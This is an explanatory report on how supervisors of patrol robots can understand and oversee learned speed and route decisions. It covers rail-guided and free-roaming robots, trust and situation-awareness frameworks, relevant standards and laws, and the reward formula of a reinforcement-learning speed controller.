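# Explaining the learned speed and route decisions of patrol robots to the people who supervise them

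## Patrol robots and the people who supervise them

A patrol robot makes rounds of a building or outdoor site and sends data from its cameras and other sensors to people elsewhere. Wholesale markets, car parks and industrial plants use these robots to supplement fixed cameras and alarms, which cover only the places where they are installed. The robot takes over the repetitive part of the watch, and a supervisor, who may be the facility's administrator or a control room operator, does the rest. The supervisor follows the video, responds to alarms, can override the robot and is responsible for the site.

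Patrol robots have mostly followed routes and speeds that people fixed in advance. Researchers have now trained software that sets a robot's speed from the camera image, and some robots on the market can leave their planned route when something blocks it. A supervisor can see such a robot accelerate or turn a corner without seeing why, so engineers have begun to attach explanations to these decisions. It is harder to determine how much the explanations help the person who has to act on them.

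### On a rail or free to roam

Most patrol robots carry a colour camera and a thermal camera. Many also have microphones, air-quality sensors or lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses. They look for different things at different sites, such as fires and fallen people in a market hall, intruders in a car park, or failing equipment in a plant.

Free-moving robots roll, walk or fly. They have to track their own position and avoid collisions, and their route can vary as well as their speed. Rail-guided robots run along a track on a ceiling or wall. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Explainable and transferable deep reinforcement learning for adaptive patrol* that a track makes the robot easier to locate, keeps it clear of people and equipment, and lets it pass above obstacles on the floor in an emergency. However, the robot can inspect only what its cameras can reach from the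 rail.

Because a rail robot's path is fixed, speed is almost the only part of its movement left to decide. This makes it a convenient case for studying explanations, since its supervisor has only one number to understand. The supervisor of a free-moving robot also has to understand its turns.

### The rail robot and its control room

Lee and colleagues, at the Japan Advanced Institute of Science and Technology and Kwangwoon University in Seoul, built their robot for large indoor facilities. Lee's doctoral dissertation, *An Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Framework for Patrol Speed Control* (2026), describes it more fully. The robot measures roughly 40 by 47 by 43 centimetres and weighs 18 kilograms. It reads a barcode at every metre of rail to determine its position, and ultrasonic sensors at the front and rear trigger an emergency stop if they detect an obstacle. It drives for at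 most an hour on a charge, then docks with a wireless charger.

The robot carries a colour camera and a thermal camera on a mount that can pan and tilt. Another sensor measures temperature, humidity, carbon dioxide, volatile organic compounds and three sizes of airborne particle once a second. The robot streams all this data to a server, which does most of the analysis. The server finds the hottest point in each thermal image and assigns it one of four levels: interest, caution, alert or danger. It also searches the colour image for people, checks their posture for signs of a fall, and raises an alarm when the air readings change abnormally. In the control room, the operator uses a single dashboard to see the live video, sensor readings and alarms, drive the robot, and aim its cameras.

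The robot has four operating modes, each with its own speed.

| Mode | Speed | Who or what starts it | Automatic detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine patrol | 0.6 m/s | The planned schedule | On throughout |
| Fast patrol | 1.2 m/s | The manager or operator, on request | Reduced or absent |
| Manual driving | About 1.0 m/s | The operator, who names a location | Off until arrival |
| Emergency | 1.5 m/s | An alarm from a linked external system | Starts on arrival |

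An operator can also stop the robot at any point, and the robot returns to its charger automatically when its battery is low. The manual driving speed is less certain than the other speeds. Both publications give 1.0 m/s, but operators drove at 0.6 or 1.2 m/s in the field trial that Lee reports.

The entry for fast patrol matters most to a supervisor, and the two publications differ on it. In the journal article, Lee and colleagues state that the robot cannot gather enough images at high speed for the detection software, so the system gives no alarms in this mode. In the dissertation, Lee makes the milder claim that the robot spends less time at each spot, which leaves fewer samples for detecting anomalies. Neither text reports a measurement of how many fires or falls the software would miss. On either account, though, the robot is worse at detecting anomalies when it moves faster. It covers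 a metre of rail in 1.7 seconds at 0.6 m/s and in about 0.8 seconds at 1.2 m/s. Since the air sensor reports once a second, the distance between readings doubles from 60 centimetres to 1.2 metres.

Lee's team installed the system on a 220-metre closed loop in an agricultural wholesale market. A full round takes about 6.1 minutes at the routine speed and 3.1 minutes at the fast one, so a manager who wants a quick look at the whole hall can get it in about half the time.

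Emergency mode involves people the least. An external alarm sends the robot to the site at its top operating speed, and the robot starts its own detection only when it arrives. Lee and colleagues therefore stress that the external source must be highly reliable. A false alarm would take the robot off its round, and the robot would not examine the stretch it passes on the way.

In all four modes, people set the speed in advance. Lee and colleagues argue that a constant speed works poorly in a busy building because the robot passes crowded areas too fast and plain ones too slowly. They propose a learned controller that continuously adjusts the speed based on the camera image. The market trial used the fixed speeds. The learned controller has so far driven the robot in simulation and on a test track.

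### Who sets speed and route in current products

Commercial robots work in a similar way, with people setting the plan and software handling interruptions. The K5, made by the American company Knightscope, is a wheeled robot about 1.6 metres tall that weighs 190 kilograms. According to Knightscope's *Built for the Real World*, nearly three quarters of the K5s in service patrol parking lots or structures.

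According to Knightscope's *How the K5 Robot Patrols Without Human Help*, the client marks the areas to cover on a map and the company's staff program the patrol routes. The client can later change the schedule and the patrol zones through a web browser. Software handles what happens along the way. The robot stops for a pedestrian, plays a spoken message, steers around the person and resumes its patrol. It also returns to its charger by itself.

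Speed matters little here. The Knightscope specification sheet gives a maximum of 3 miles per hour (1.3 m/s), close to the speed of the rail robot's fast patrol. Donaldson explains in *Knightscope K5 robot*, a 2025 profile in the trade magazine Uncrewed Systems Technology, that the company chose to run the robot slowly for safety and reliability instead of designing it for variable speeds in diverse conditions.

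Knightscope's robot steers and charges itself, but people still monitor its video. The company's page is therefore only partly right to advertise patrols without human help and say the robot needs no "babysitting". Donaldson reports that police dispatchers or officers receive the video when the client is a police force, while Knightscope's own analysts watch around the clock for private clients who cannot. SecurityInfoWatch's *Knightscope Autonomous Security Force*, a notice from September 2026, lists the firm's newer K7 in a package that includes licensed guards as well as human analysts.

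Some customers have stopped using patrol robots. Vugrincic (2026), in *DubBot robot 'retires' from Dublin police after less than a year*, reported that the city of Dublin, Ohio, ended its trial of a K5 in a parking garage in May 2026. In nearly ten months, the robot had identified no criminal incidents and helped with no arrests, at a final cost of $67,548. A city spokeswoman said it did not fully meet the city's operational needs, but she did not mention its driving. The market is also small. Iowa Public Radio's *The rise and fall of AI-assisted robot guards and cops* (2026) cites a Proof News count of at least 21 security robot systems deployed in the United States in the past decade.

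Software controls more of the route for Spot, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics that makes inspection rounds at construction sites, oil and gas installations and utilities. Boston Dynamics' *Autonomy Technical Summary* explains that a person must still drive the robot through the site by hand first, to record a map of waypoints, which are places the robot can go, and edges, which connect them. On later rounds the robot walks from waypoint to waypoint and stays inside a corridor around each edge. If it loses track of its position, it reports that it is lost and does not try to recover, so operators have to watch for that status and step in.

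When a path is blocked, the software looks for another route along the recorded connections and tries alternative waypoints close to the originals. If those attempts fail, a feature described in Boston Dynamics' *Directed Exploration* lets the robot leave the recorded connections and use its sensors to find a clear path to a nearby waypoint. In the company's example, door A was open and door B was closed during recording. Somebody later closes A and opens B, and the robot goes through B, where it has never walked before. The feature is on by default. A supervisor can switch it off by unticking the "Drive around large obstacles" box, but the robot will still replan along connections already on its map.

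Boston Dynamics' *Mission Service*, by contrast, lists Spot's speed as a command parameter that the mission's author sets. People on site cannot always change it. Ishikawa, who was testing Spot in a factory through a third-party application called inRobot, wrote on the supplier's forum that the robot walked its missions at 1.6 m/s, which felt dangerous and exceeded the 1.0 m/s limit in the company's safety rules. The supplier replied that others had raised the same point and that it was looking into a way to configure speed. This is a single complaint, but it shows a user unable to change even a constant speed that involved no learning.

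Some designs give the software more control. In Carnegie Mellon University's *System Summary*, a 2026 student project built around Knightscope's robots, a security officer picks a patrol plan, and an AI system can suggest waypoints for it. When the software detects an anomaly, such as a person lying on the ground, it immediately redirects the robot there. The officer then looks at the video and confirms or dismisses the emergency. The robot therefore changes course before a person judges the situation, which reverses the usual order. This use is planned but not yet a product.

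### Learned policies, explanations and trust

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, arranged in successive layers. It takes the pixel values of an image as input and produces an output, which for the rail robot is a single number, a speed. A training procedure adjusts the weights until the outputs score well, so no engineer writes down the rule that links the image to the output.

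Reinforcement learning is one such procedure. At each step the program receives an observation, takes an action and gets a reward, a number calculated from a formula that the designers wrote. Training searches for the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. Later rewards usually count for less, so the total is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ and so on, where γ is between 0 and 1. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns what the robot senses into an action. Because training fits the policy to the reward formula, any difference between the formula and what the supervisor cares about carries over into the robot's behaviour.

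People can read some models directly. A supervisor can check a rule such as "drive at 0.6 m/s when more than five people are in view, otherwise at 1.2" against the video and use it to predict the next change of speed. Small decision trees and simple linear formulas are also readable. A network with thousands of weights or more is not, so researchers give it a post hoc explanation, computed after training and from outside the model. The rail robot's post hoc explanation is a heat map over the camera image that marks the regions said to have influenced the speed. Lee cautions that post hoc explanations offer approximate insight and no causal proof, and does not treat them as a safety guarantee on their own.

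Explanations of this sort are supposed to support trust. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard account, treats trust as an attitude, namely the expectation that a system will help a person reach their goals in a situation where the person is uncertain and vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, which here means letting the robot proceed rather than overriding it. A supervisor may rely on a robot without trusting it much, for example because they have six other screens to watch.

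Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the system can do. People who trust a system too much rely on it where it fails, and those who trust it too little neglect it where it works. Lee and See add that trust should be specific to particular functions and moments. A well-calibrated supervisor of the rail robot would count on its fire alarms during a routine patrol and expect little from them during a fast one. An explanation that raised trust in the alarms equally for both kinds of patrol would make this supervisor's judgement worse.

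### When to step in

Suppose the rail robot is running on its learned policy, and the dashboard shows it accelerating from 0.6 to 1.1 m/s along a 20-metre row of stalls. If its speeds were fixed, the supervisor would know that somebody had ordered a fast patrol or that something had broken, but a learned policy changes speed in normal operation. The stalls may be shut and bare, in which case the higher speed is appropriate. Or the lights over the row may have failed, so that the network is responding to a dark, featureless image and the detection software is getting fewer pictures of a place where it needs more. The supervisor has about 18 seconds to find out which before the robot has passed the row.

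The supervisor of a free-moving robot also has to decide whether to intervene when the robot leaves its usual round through an unexpected door. The robot may be avoiding a pallet that blocks the corridor, or it may be heading into an area where forklifts are working. Stopping it delays the patrol, and frequent stops use up the labour that the robot was meant to save. Letting it continue risks a collision or a missed part of the patrol, and the supervisor has to accept that risk while guessing at the robot's reason for the detour.

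## What a supervisor needs to know about speed and route

A supervisor who sees the rail robot accelerate along a dim aisle has seconds to decide whether to stop it. The next morning, the same person may have to explain why the robot drove past a smouldering pallet. Months earlier, somebody had to approve the robot for that aisle. These tasks raise different questions about speed and route, and an explanation that helps with one may not help with another.

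### During a patrol

Supervisors watching a live patrol first have to judge whether a speed is normal for the place. They can do this without knowing anything about the network if they can compare this round with earlier ones. The rail robot reads a barcode at every metre, so its makers could log the speed at each position and show that the robot usually passes this row at 0.6 or 0.7 m/s at this hour. Supervisors of a free-moving robot similarly need to know whether it has taken this detour before and where the detour ends.

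The next decision is whether to stop the robot, and that depends on what will happen if nobody does. Zhou, Hong and Porfirio (2026), in *Attune*, a paper on where robot operators look, distinguish operators who watch camera feeds continuously from those who turn to a robot only after an alert. The second group may not have seen the speed change, so they need a short account of what led up to it. In both cases, one person often watches several robots. Zhou and colleagues want designers to keep a robot on a routine task from drawing the operator's eyes away from one on a risky task. A heat map that flickers at every change of speed could cause that distraction.

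Experience also affects when people step in. Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026), in *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, asked 27 research staff and doctoral students to supervise a simulated tracked robot exploring four tunnels. Everyone saw the same recorded run and could intervene once per tunnel by giving the robot a point to drive to. The 11 novices stepped in significantly earlier than the 11 intermediate and five experienced participants, who waited until closer to when the robot was truly stuck. Novices reacted to plain cues, such as a robot stalled near a wall, while people who knew the robot gave it time to recover. The statistical test appears to treat each person's four runs as independent, which overstates how certain the difference is in a sample of 27.

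A stalled robot is easy to see, but a patrol robot that drives too fast through a dark row still moves smoothly and stays on course, so the cues the novices relied on are missing.

### After an incident and before the robot goes live

After an incident the supervisor has more time, but the answer has to satisfy other people. *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation*, a 2026 paper on AI that runs building systems, points out that facility managers are legally responsible for safety and comfort. It says they must be able to understand why the AI made a decision, override it, and explain failures to tenants or regulators.

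The supervisor has to find out why the robot passed the smouldering pallet so fast, whether the detection software was running, and whether anything in the image should have slowed the robot down. Answering these questions requires a record made at the time, with the camera image, the speed, the operating mode, any override and the network version. If the maker has since retrained the network, an explanation computed from the new version describes a different controller.

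At commissioning, the supervisor needs to know how the policy behaves across conditions that may not have occurred yet, such as when the lights are off, the shutters are down or a wet floor is full of reflections. An explanation of one decision is little help with this. A supervisor who knows where the robot will behave badly can set a speed limit for one stretch of rail, or keep a free-moving robot out of an area where forklifts work. *Interpretability requirements*, Ward's guidance from a safety programme at the University of York, makes a similar distinction between a project that may have to explain accidents afterwards for legal reasons and one that cannot accept any accident and so gives priority to predicting what the model will do.

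### Three levels of awareness

Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have long used the idea of situation awareness to sort such needs. They first developed it for pilots in automated cockpits. In Mica Endsley's 1995 definition, a person perceives what is around them, comprehends what it means and projects what will happen next. In the dim aisle, the supervisor perceives a dark picture and a speed of 1.1 m/s. They comprehend that the lights have failed, so the detection software is receiving poorer images. They project that the robot will leave the row in 18 seconds without checking it properly. Some of this knowledge comes from outside the robot, such as from the electrician who switched off the circuit.

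*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a US Army Research Laboratory report, applies the three levels to screen design. At level 1, the screen shows the robot's state, goals and proposed actions. Level 2 adds the robot's reasoning and the constraints it considered, and level 3 adds the predicted outcome, the chance of success and the uncertainty in both.

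*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) adapts the levels to explainable AI, the field that builds explanations for models that people cannot read. Its explanations cover what the system did, why it did it, and what it would do next or under other conditions. Sanneman and Shah derive explanations from the person's task, whereas Chen and colleagues start from what the robot can report about itself. Sanneman and Shah also move the system's goals from level 1 to level 2, because a goal helps to explain an action, and add hypothetical cases to level 3.

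| Level | Endsley: what the supervisor knows | Chen and colleagues: what the screen shows | Sanneman and Shah: what the explanation covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The robot is doing 1.1 m/s in a dark row | Current speed, next planned speed, purpose of the round | The network received a dark image and chose 1.1 m/s |
| 2 | The lights have failed and detection is getting poorer images | Why the speed rose, and within what limits | Why 1.1 m/s suits the goal set in training, and 0.6 does not |
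| 3 | The robot will leave the row without a proper check | Where it will slow down, how likely it is to miss something, how uncertain that is | What speed it would choose with the lights on |

The frameworks differ on whether a person needs all three levels. Sanneman and Shah, following Endsley, hold that someone working towards a goal needs all of them. Chen and colleagues treat the levels as separate aspects and suggest that an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome.

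The example of the dim aisle supports Chen and colleagues' view, at least for the first 18 seconds. Suppose the dashboard showed that the robot would stay at 1.1 m/s to the end of the row, and that fire and fall detection was unreliable at that speed in that light. The supervisor could slow the robot at once, without knowing why it had sped up. The supervisor would need the reason later, to judge whether the same thing will happen tomorrow and to decide whether to call an electrician or the robot's maker.

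Level 3 is hard to supply, however, because it first requires measuring how often detection fails at each speed and light level. Lee and colleagues have published no such measurement for the rail robot. A confident but wrong prediction on the dashboard would be worse than no prediction.

Chen and colleagues also set out what a good screen should achieve, based on whether the robot is right and how the operator responds. The operator should let the robot proceed when it is right and override it when it is wrong. Stopping a robot that was right is disuse, and accepting a wrong decision is misuse. The operator can also spot an error but correct it badly. For example, a supervisor might see that 1.1 m/s is too fast and halt the robot at the far end of the row, which leaves the row unchecked and makes the rest of the round late.

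Better information should therefore raise trust only when the robot is reliable. Chen and colleagues state that more transparency should lower trust in an unreliable system. The group that developed the model has since tested its levels in simulated missions, and *Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency For Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* summarises those tests.

Every added item also takes time to read. *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments* (2026), which considers robots in nuclear sites, warns that too much detail can delay an operator's own decision at a critical moment, and recommends involving operators in designing and evaluating the explanations. Sanneman and Shah recommend using goal-directed task analysis, an established procedure, to choose what to include. An analyst interviews the people who do the job, lists their goals and sub-goals,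 writes down the decisions each sub-goal requires, and works out what a person must know at each level to make each decision.

For the rail robot, one goal would be to notice every fire in the hall. A sub-goal would be to check every row on every round, and one decision under it would be whether to send the robot back over a row it has just passed. To decide, the supervisor needs to know which metres the robot covered too fast, or in too little light, for detection to work. A list of those metres would be more useful here than any explanation of the network's reasons.

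Sanneman and Shah propose testing explanations with a method of Endsley's that compares what a person believes with the true state of the system. An experimenter could pause a simulated patrol in the dim row, ask the supervisor how fast the robot is going, why, and what it will do at the corner, and check the answers against the log. This measures what the supervisor has understood, unlike asking whether they liked the explanation.

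### Why, why not and what if

The levels describe kinds of information, but a supervisor is more likely to have a question in mind. Researchers have also sorted questions into types, and the most important here are why, why not and what if.

A supervisor who asks "Why did it speed up?" wants the cause of that one decision. A useful answer would be that the image was dark and nearly uniform, and that the network had learned in training to choose a higher speed for such images. The answer "because the upper left of the picture mattered" is less useful, because the supervisor would still have to work out what about that area mattered.

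The question "Why not 0.6 m/s?" adds an alternative, called a foil. Sanneman and Shah, drawing on earlier work by Miller, argue that people asking for an explanation usually have a foil in mind even when they do not mention it. The right answer depends on the foil. If a supervisor expected the normal patrol speed, the answer should explain what was different about this row, and if they expected the robot to stop, it should explain that darkness alone does not trigger a stop. For a free-moving robot, the foil is usually the planned route, so the answer should explain what ruled that route out.

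A supervisor who asks "What if the lights were on?" wants a prediction. Sanneman and Shah distinguish two versions of this question. In forward simulation, a person changes the situation and asks what the system would do. In backward reasoning, the person names the result they want and asks what would produce it, for example how bright the row would have to be for the robot to stay below 0.7 m/s. During commissioning, a supervisor can turn the answer to the second kind of question into a site rule that these lamps stay on during patrols.

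In *Why and why not explanations improve the intelligibility of context-aware intelligent systems* (2009), Lim, Dey and Avrahami compared several kinds of explanation in a controlled study with more than 200 participants. Context-aware systems act on information that the user has not typed in. Participants who saw why the system had acted understood it better and trusted it more. Those who saw why it had not acted differently understood it less well, though they still performed adequately. The result suggests that explaining why a system did not do something else does not always make its behaviour clearer. This may not hold for patrol robots, whose supervisors work under time pressure and can stop the machine.

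### What people in comparable jobs ask for

Nobody appears to have published a study of what patrol robot supervisors want explained. In *Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Patrol Speed Control of Rail-Guided Robot System*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2024), who made the rail robot, start from the assumption that users find existing systems hard to trust because these give no understandable basis for their decisions. They propose the heat map as a remedy and evaluated it together with the controller in a simulated warehouse, but they report no interviews or tests with administrators.

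Wells and Bednarz (2021), in *Explainable AI and Reinforcement Learning*, reviewed 25 papers on explaining systems trained by reinforcement learning. Sixteen used examples from video games and only four from robotics, and the reviewers named the lack of user studies as a main limitation.

The closest evidence comes from people in other jobs. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, interviewed 18 mid-career and senior professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. The interviewees needed to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. Some needed to understand it well enough to explain it to others, as a facility manager must after an incident. They also wanted access to engineers and vendors they trusted. A market hall supervisor, for example, might need the phone number of someone at the robot's maker who can read the logs.

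Only about half of the interviewees said that they always wanted explanations, or that they needed better ones than they had. This fits poorly with the claim in *Software Engineering for AI-driven Building Operation* that explainability is a prerequisite for adoption, and that operators disable what they do not trust. That paper argues for the claim but does not test it on operators. The interviews are evidence, but from a small group who all held postgraduate degrees. Only four called themselves end-users, and none of them had that as their main current role. A night guard with no engineer to ask might want more explanation than these interviewees did, or only a reliable alarm.

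Supervisors also need explanations they can act on. *Human-Centricity in Industry 5.0* (2026), a survey of systems that sense and respond to factory workers, concludes that standard methods give results that data scientists can interpret but factory-floor operators can rarely act on. In its example of a system that monitors workers for fatigue, the explanation method identified chest-sensor movement and maximum heart rate as the strongest predictors, and a dashboard displayed physiological signs beside a fatigue score. A shift leader still has to work out whether to move the worker to another task. A heat map has the same weakness because it ranks parts of the input without showing the supervisor what to do about them.

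Liu, Wei and colleagues used goal-directed task analysis in a nuclear plant control room. They interviewed experienced operators and mapped what operators need to know to run the deaerator system, one part of the water supply. The study covered only that subsystem, which suggests how detailed the method is. A similar study of a patrol robot's control room would be smaller.

Reports from working sites raise more basic concerns. In interviews for *Enhancing Worker Safety in Harbors Using Quadruped Robots* (2026), most port workers welcomed robots as a way to make their work safer, but a few feared for jobs and some doubted that robots would be as precise as people. Of the 21 security robot deployments that Proof News counted, at least 13 have ended, according to 404 Media's *The Roboguard Revolution is Short-Circuiting*. San Antonio's airport tested a Knightscope robot for a month in 2024 and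 decided not to lease it. A spokesperson said that the robot had trouble scanning badges, communicating and finding its way, and did not respond efficiently when a door alarm sounded.

The officials quoted in that article complained about results and, in Salem, Oregon, cited a lack of funding. None complained about not knowing why the robot moved as it did, perhaps because people set most of the routes and speeds of such robots. Even so, a supervisor probably wants to know whether the robot is doing its job before asking how it chose its speed.

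### What a picture of the scene cannot show

That order of priorities is a problem for the heat map. The heat map gives reasons, which places it at Sanneman and Shah's second level, but several of the supervisor's most urgent questions are not about reasons.

A supervisor needs to know whether detection still works at the new speed. One network sets the rail robot's speed, while separate software on the server detects people and falls. A heat map computed from the speed network shows only which regions affected the speed, so a person lying on the floor in a bright patch could still go undetected.

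Speed affects detection partly by changing how long each spot stays in view. If the camera covers a stretch of aisle w metres long and the robot moves at v metres per second, each spot is in view for w/v seconds. With a three-metre view, that is 5 seconds at 0.6 m/s and 2.7 seconds at 1.1 m/s. At ten images a second, the software has 50 images in which to detect a fallen person at the lower speed and 27 at the higher one. In a dark row, many of those images may be useless for the same reason, so the extra images at the lower speed may help less than they would if each were an independent chance. A dashboard could show the time in view and a measured detection rate as separate numbers.

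The supervisor also needs to know what the robot missed. Nobody can mark an undetected fire on a picture, and the heat map covers only what was in front of the camera. A plan of the hall could at least show where to look again by shading every stretch the robot had passed too quickly or with its camera pointing elsewhere. It could also show where the air readings were sparse.

A supervisor also needs to know how sure the system is. The rail robot's network outputs a single speed, without a range or a probability. It does this whether a row was absent from its training data or appeared there many times, and the heat map looks equally definite in both cases. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) says that people overseeing a system must be aware of, among other things, its current and projected performance, its status and the information it has.

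A sentence can convey some of this more easily than a picture. Wells and Bednarz describe a simulated scouting robot, built by Pynadath and colleagues, that advised human teammates whether a building was safe to enter. One of its messages warned that its image processing would miss gunmen 30% of the time. If somebody had measured the rail robot's miss rate, its equivalent message might be "at this speed I miss one fall in five". A supervisor could act on that immediately, although it doesn't explain why the robot chose the speed.

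### What standards and laws require

Some existing rules call for makers to provide this kind of information, but few clearly cover patrol robots. The closest match to the supervisor's questions is IEEE 7001, a voluntary standard that the engineering association IEEE approved in 2021. It applies to autonomous systems, including robots, and grades their transparency from 0 to 5 separately for users, bystanders, certifiers, accident investigators and legal experts. For users, the lower grades call for documentation and training material. Grade 3 requires a way to ask the system why it has just done something, and grade 4 requires a way to ask what it would do in a given situation. Grade 5 requires continuous explanation adapted to the user. A heat map shown on request might count towards grade 3, but a supervisor could not use it to find out what the robot would do in a given situation.

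The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets binding requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Under Article 13, the maker must tell the organisation using the system what the system can do, how accurate it is, and in what foreseeable circumstances it may create risks. Article 14 requires the system to be designed so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice malfunctions, avoid over-relying on it, and override or stop it. The two articles cover much of what a supervisor needs at commissioning and during a patrol.

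Whether the EU AI Act's high-risk duties apply depends on what the robot does. The Act's list of high-risk uses does not include patrolling, but it does include identifying people at a distance by their faces and some safety functions in critical infrastructure. A network that only sets the speed, on a robot with a separate emergency stop, may well not count as high-risk. The Act set August 2026 and August 2027 as the start dates for most high-risk duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Buyers of robots for use in the EU should therefore ask the maker which date it is working to.

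The EU Machinery Regulation of 2023 fits patrol robots more closely. It applies from 20 January 2027, and until then the older Machinery Directive governs new machines. The regulation requires autonomous mobile machinery to have, where relevant, a supervisory function through which a person can receive information remotely and stop or restart the machine. That information must give a complete and accurate view of the machine's operation and movement, and must warn of dangerous situations that need intervention. Free-moving robots such as Spot appear to be covered, but it is less clear whether a robot on a ceiling rail is. The regulation also requires machines whose behaviour develops through learning to tell operators, where relevant, what they are going to do and why, in a form operators can understand.

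South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires operators of "high-impact" AI to explain its results and the main criteria behind them as far as technically possible, and to provide for human supervision. The law defines high-impact AI by listed fields such as energy, drinking water, nuclear facilities and transport. A patrol robot in a nuclear plant could qualify if its decisions affect safe operation, while one in a wholesale market probably would not.

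## How a learned controller sets patrol speed

The rail robot's learned controller takes a camera image and the robot's current speed and returns a new speed, up to ten times a second. A supervisor cannot read the controller's network, but can read the short reward formula used to train it, which shows what speed the controller was trained to aim for.

### From image to speed

The controller works on an image of 64 by 64 pixels, each with three colour values, for a total of 12,288 numbers. A convolutional neural network, which picks out local patterns such as edges and textures, reduces these to 4,096 features. Lee and colleagues add the current speed, which gives the controller a state of 4,097 numbers.

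The actor network then sets the speed. It has two layers of 2,049 units, and each unit computes a weighted sum of all the numbers from the layer before, replacing negative results with zero. A final unit combines the second layer's outputs into one number and applies the tanh function, which always gives a value between −1 and 1. This keeps the speed within set limits. The actor has about 12.6 million weights, not counting the convolutional network.

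The rail robot's speed controller does not use the thermal camera or the air sensor, so a hot spot that the colour camera cannot see will not slow the robot. The controller also receives only one image at a time, so it cannot tell a running person from one standing in mid-stride. In *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015) gave their image-trained networks three successive frames so that the networks could infer motion.

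Lee adds that the controller runs on the external server, not the robot, so a supervisor should also find out what the robot does when the connection drops.

### Training the actor and the critic

Lee's team trained the actor with deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an algorithm that Lillicrap and colleagues introduced for actions that vary continuously, such as a speed or a steering angle. The method is old for the field, but researchers are still improving it, as in *Enhancing Deep Deterministic Policy Gradients on Continuous Control Tasks* (2025). "Deterministic" means that the same input always gives the same output, so after an incident, an investigator with a full record can reproduce the command exactly.

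Lillicrap and colleagues wanted continuous outputs because dividing actions into steps quickly produces too many combinations. An arm with seven joints and three settings per joint has 2,187. This argument is weak for a robot that controls a single speed, since 16 settings spaced 0.1 m/s apart would cover the range from standstill to 1.5 m/s.

The training took place in a simulated warehouse built with Unity, a video game engine. A virtual robot ran along a straight rail four metres above the floor, with a side-mounted camera tilted 45 degrees downwards. Some stretches of the aisle were empty and others held dense groups of workers or visitors.

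DDPG trains a second network, the critic, alongside the actor. The critic takes the state and a proposed speed, and estimates the total reward that will follow. This estimate is usually written Q. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The actor proposes a speed, and the program adds random noise to it so that the robot also tries other speeds.
2. The simulator moves the robot and returns a reward and the next image. The program stores the whole step in a memory that holds the latest 30,000.
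3. The program draws 128 stored steps at random. For each one it computes a target, y = r + γQ′, which is the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the next state. It then adjusts the critic to shrink the squared difference (y − Q)².
4. The critic shows whether a slightly higher or lower speed would raise Q, and the program shifts the actor's weights in that direction.

Random draws are necessary because successive images look almost the same, and training on them in order would skew the result. The mark on Q′ means that the estimate comes from copies of the two networks, which move 0.1% of the way towards the current versions at each update. Without these copies, the critic's training target would change whenever the critic did. Lillicrap and colleagues found that learning without them went very poorly in many of their tasks.

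The discount factor γ is 0.9, so a reward ten steps ahead counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The controller makes ten decisions a second, so ten steps take one second, in which the robot travels 60 centimetres along the rail at its routine speed. The benefit of preparing for a crowd that is still several metres away therefore has almost no effect on the controller's decisions.

Lee and colleagues print the critic's formula without the target y. As printed, the formula would push every estimate towards zero, but their critic's estimates settled at about 9, so the omission looks like a misprint. They also acknowledge that critics of this kind tend to estimate values inaccurately, and leave the usual remedy, a second critic, for future work.

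### The reward and the speed it favours

At every step the simulator scores the robot with this formula:

reward = −|Ed − Ef · v / (fps · w)|

Here v is the speed in metres per second, fps is the number of images per second, and w is the width of the camera's view along the rail, in metres. The robot travels v/fps metres between consecutive images, so v/(fps · w) is the share of each image that is new. Ef is the entropy of the current image, and multiplying Ef by the new share estimates how much new information the image contains. Ed is the amount of new information that the designers want from each image.

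Image entropy measures how varied an image's pixel values are. For a greyscale image, the usual formula is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the share of pixels that have a given shade and the sum covers all shades. An image in a single shade has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that uses all 256 shades equally has an entropy of 8 bits.

None of the rail robot publications states which speed is best, but it follows from the formula. The reward can never exceed zero, and it reaches zero when the new information equals Ed, that is, when Ef · v / (fps · w) = Ed. Solving for v gives the best speed, v*:

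v* = Ed · fps · w / Ef

If v* is within the robot's speed limits and the robot can reach it without delay, a controller that holds v* at every step receives a total reward of zero. This is the highest total possible, so planning ahead could not improve on it. The reward also equals −(Ef / (fps · w)) · |v − v*|, so the same speed error lowers the reward more where the picture is more varied.

The journal article gives no value for Ed, so this example uses an assumed value of 0.12 bits, with fps set to 10. A camera with a 60-degree field of view that looks straight down from three metres covers a width of 3.46 metres. The best speed is then 4.15 divided by the entropy.

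| Entropy of the image | A view that might have it | Best speed v* | Time each spot stays in view |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 bits | Crowded stalls | 0.59 m/s | 5.8 s |
| 5 bits | Plain, well-lit aisle | 0.83 m/s | 4.2 s |
| 3 bits | Dark or smoke-filled aisle | 1.38 m/s | 2.5 s |

The target behaviour is for the robot to go slower when the picture is more varied, and twice as fast when the picture's entropy is halved. A supervisor could remember this rule and check it against the live video.

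The formula also reveals a problem with moving the controller to another site. The simulated rail hung four metres above the floor, while the team's later laboratory rail hung at three. If the cameras have the same field of view, the laboratory camera sees a strip only three quarters as wide, so the best speed for a given entropy is a quarter lower. The network does not receive w as an input and the team transferred it without retuning, so by this calculation it would drive about a third too fast on the lower rail. Anyone commissioning such a robot should ask what rail height and camera angle the training assumed. The calculation of the new share also depends on the camera's direction. It works for a camera that looks sideways or down, as the simulated one did, but would not hold for the forward-facing images mentioned in Lee's abstract.

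### Entropy is not danger

The reward contains no term for people, fire or risk. Lee and colleagues conclude that the robot learned to slow down in "visually complex or hazardous areas", but only the slowing in visually complex areas follows from the reward. In the simulated warehouse, the visually complex places were also the ones with people in them, so slowing for visual variety looked the same as slowing for people.

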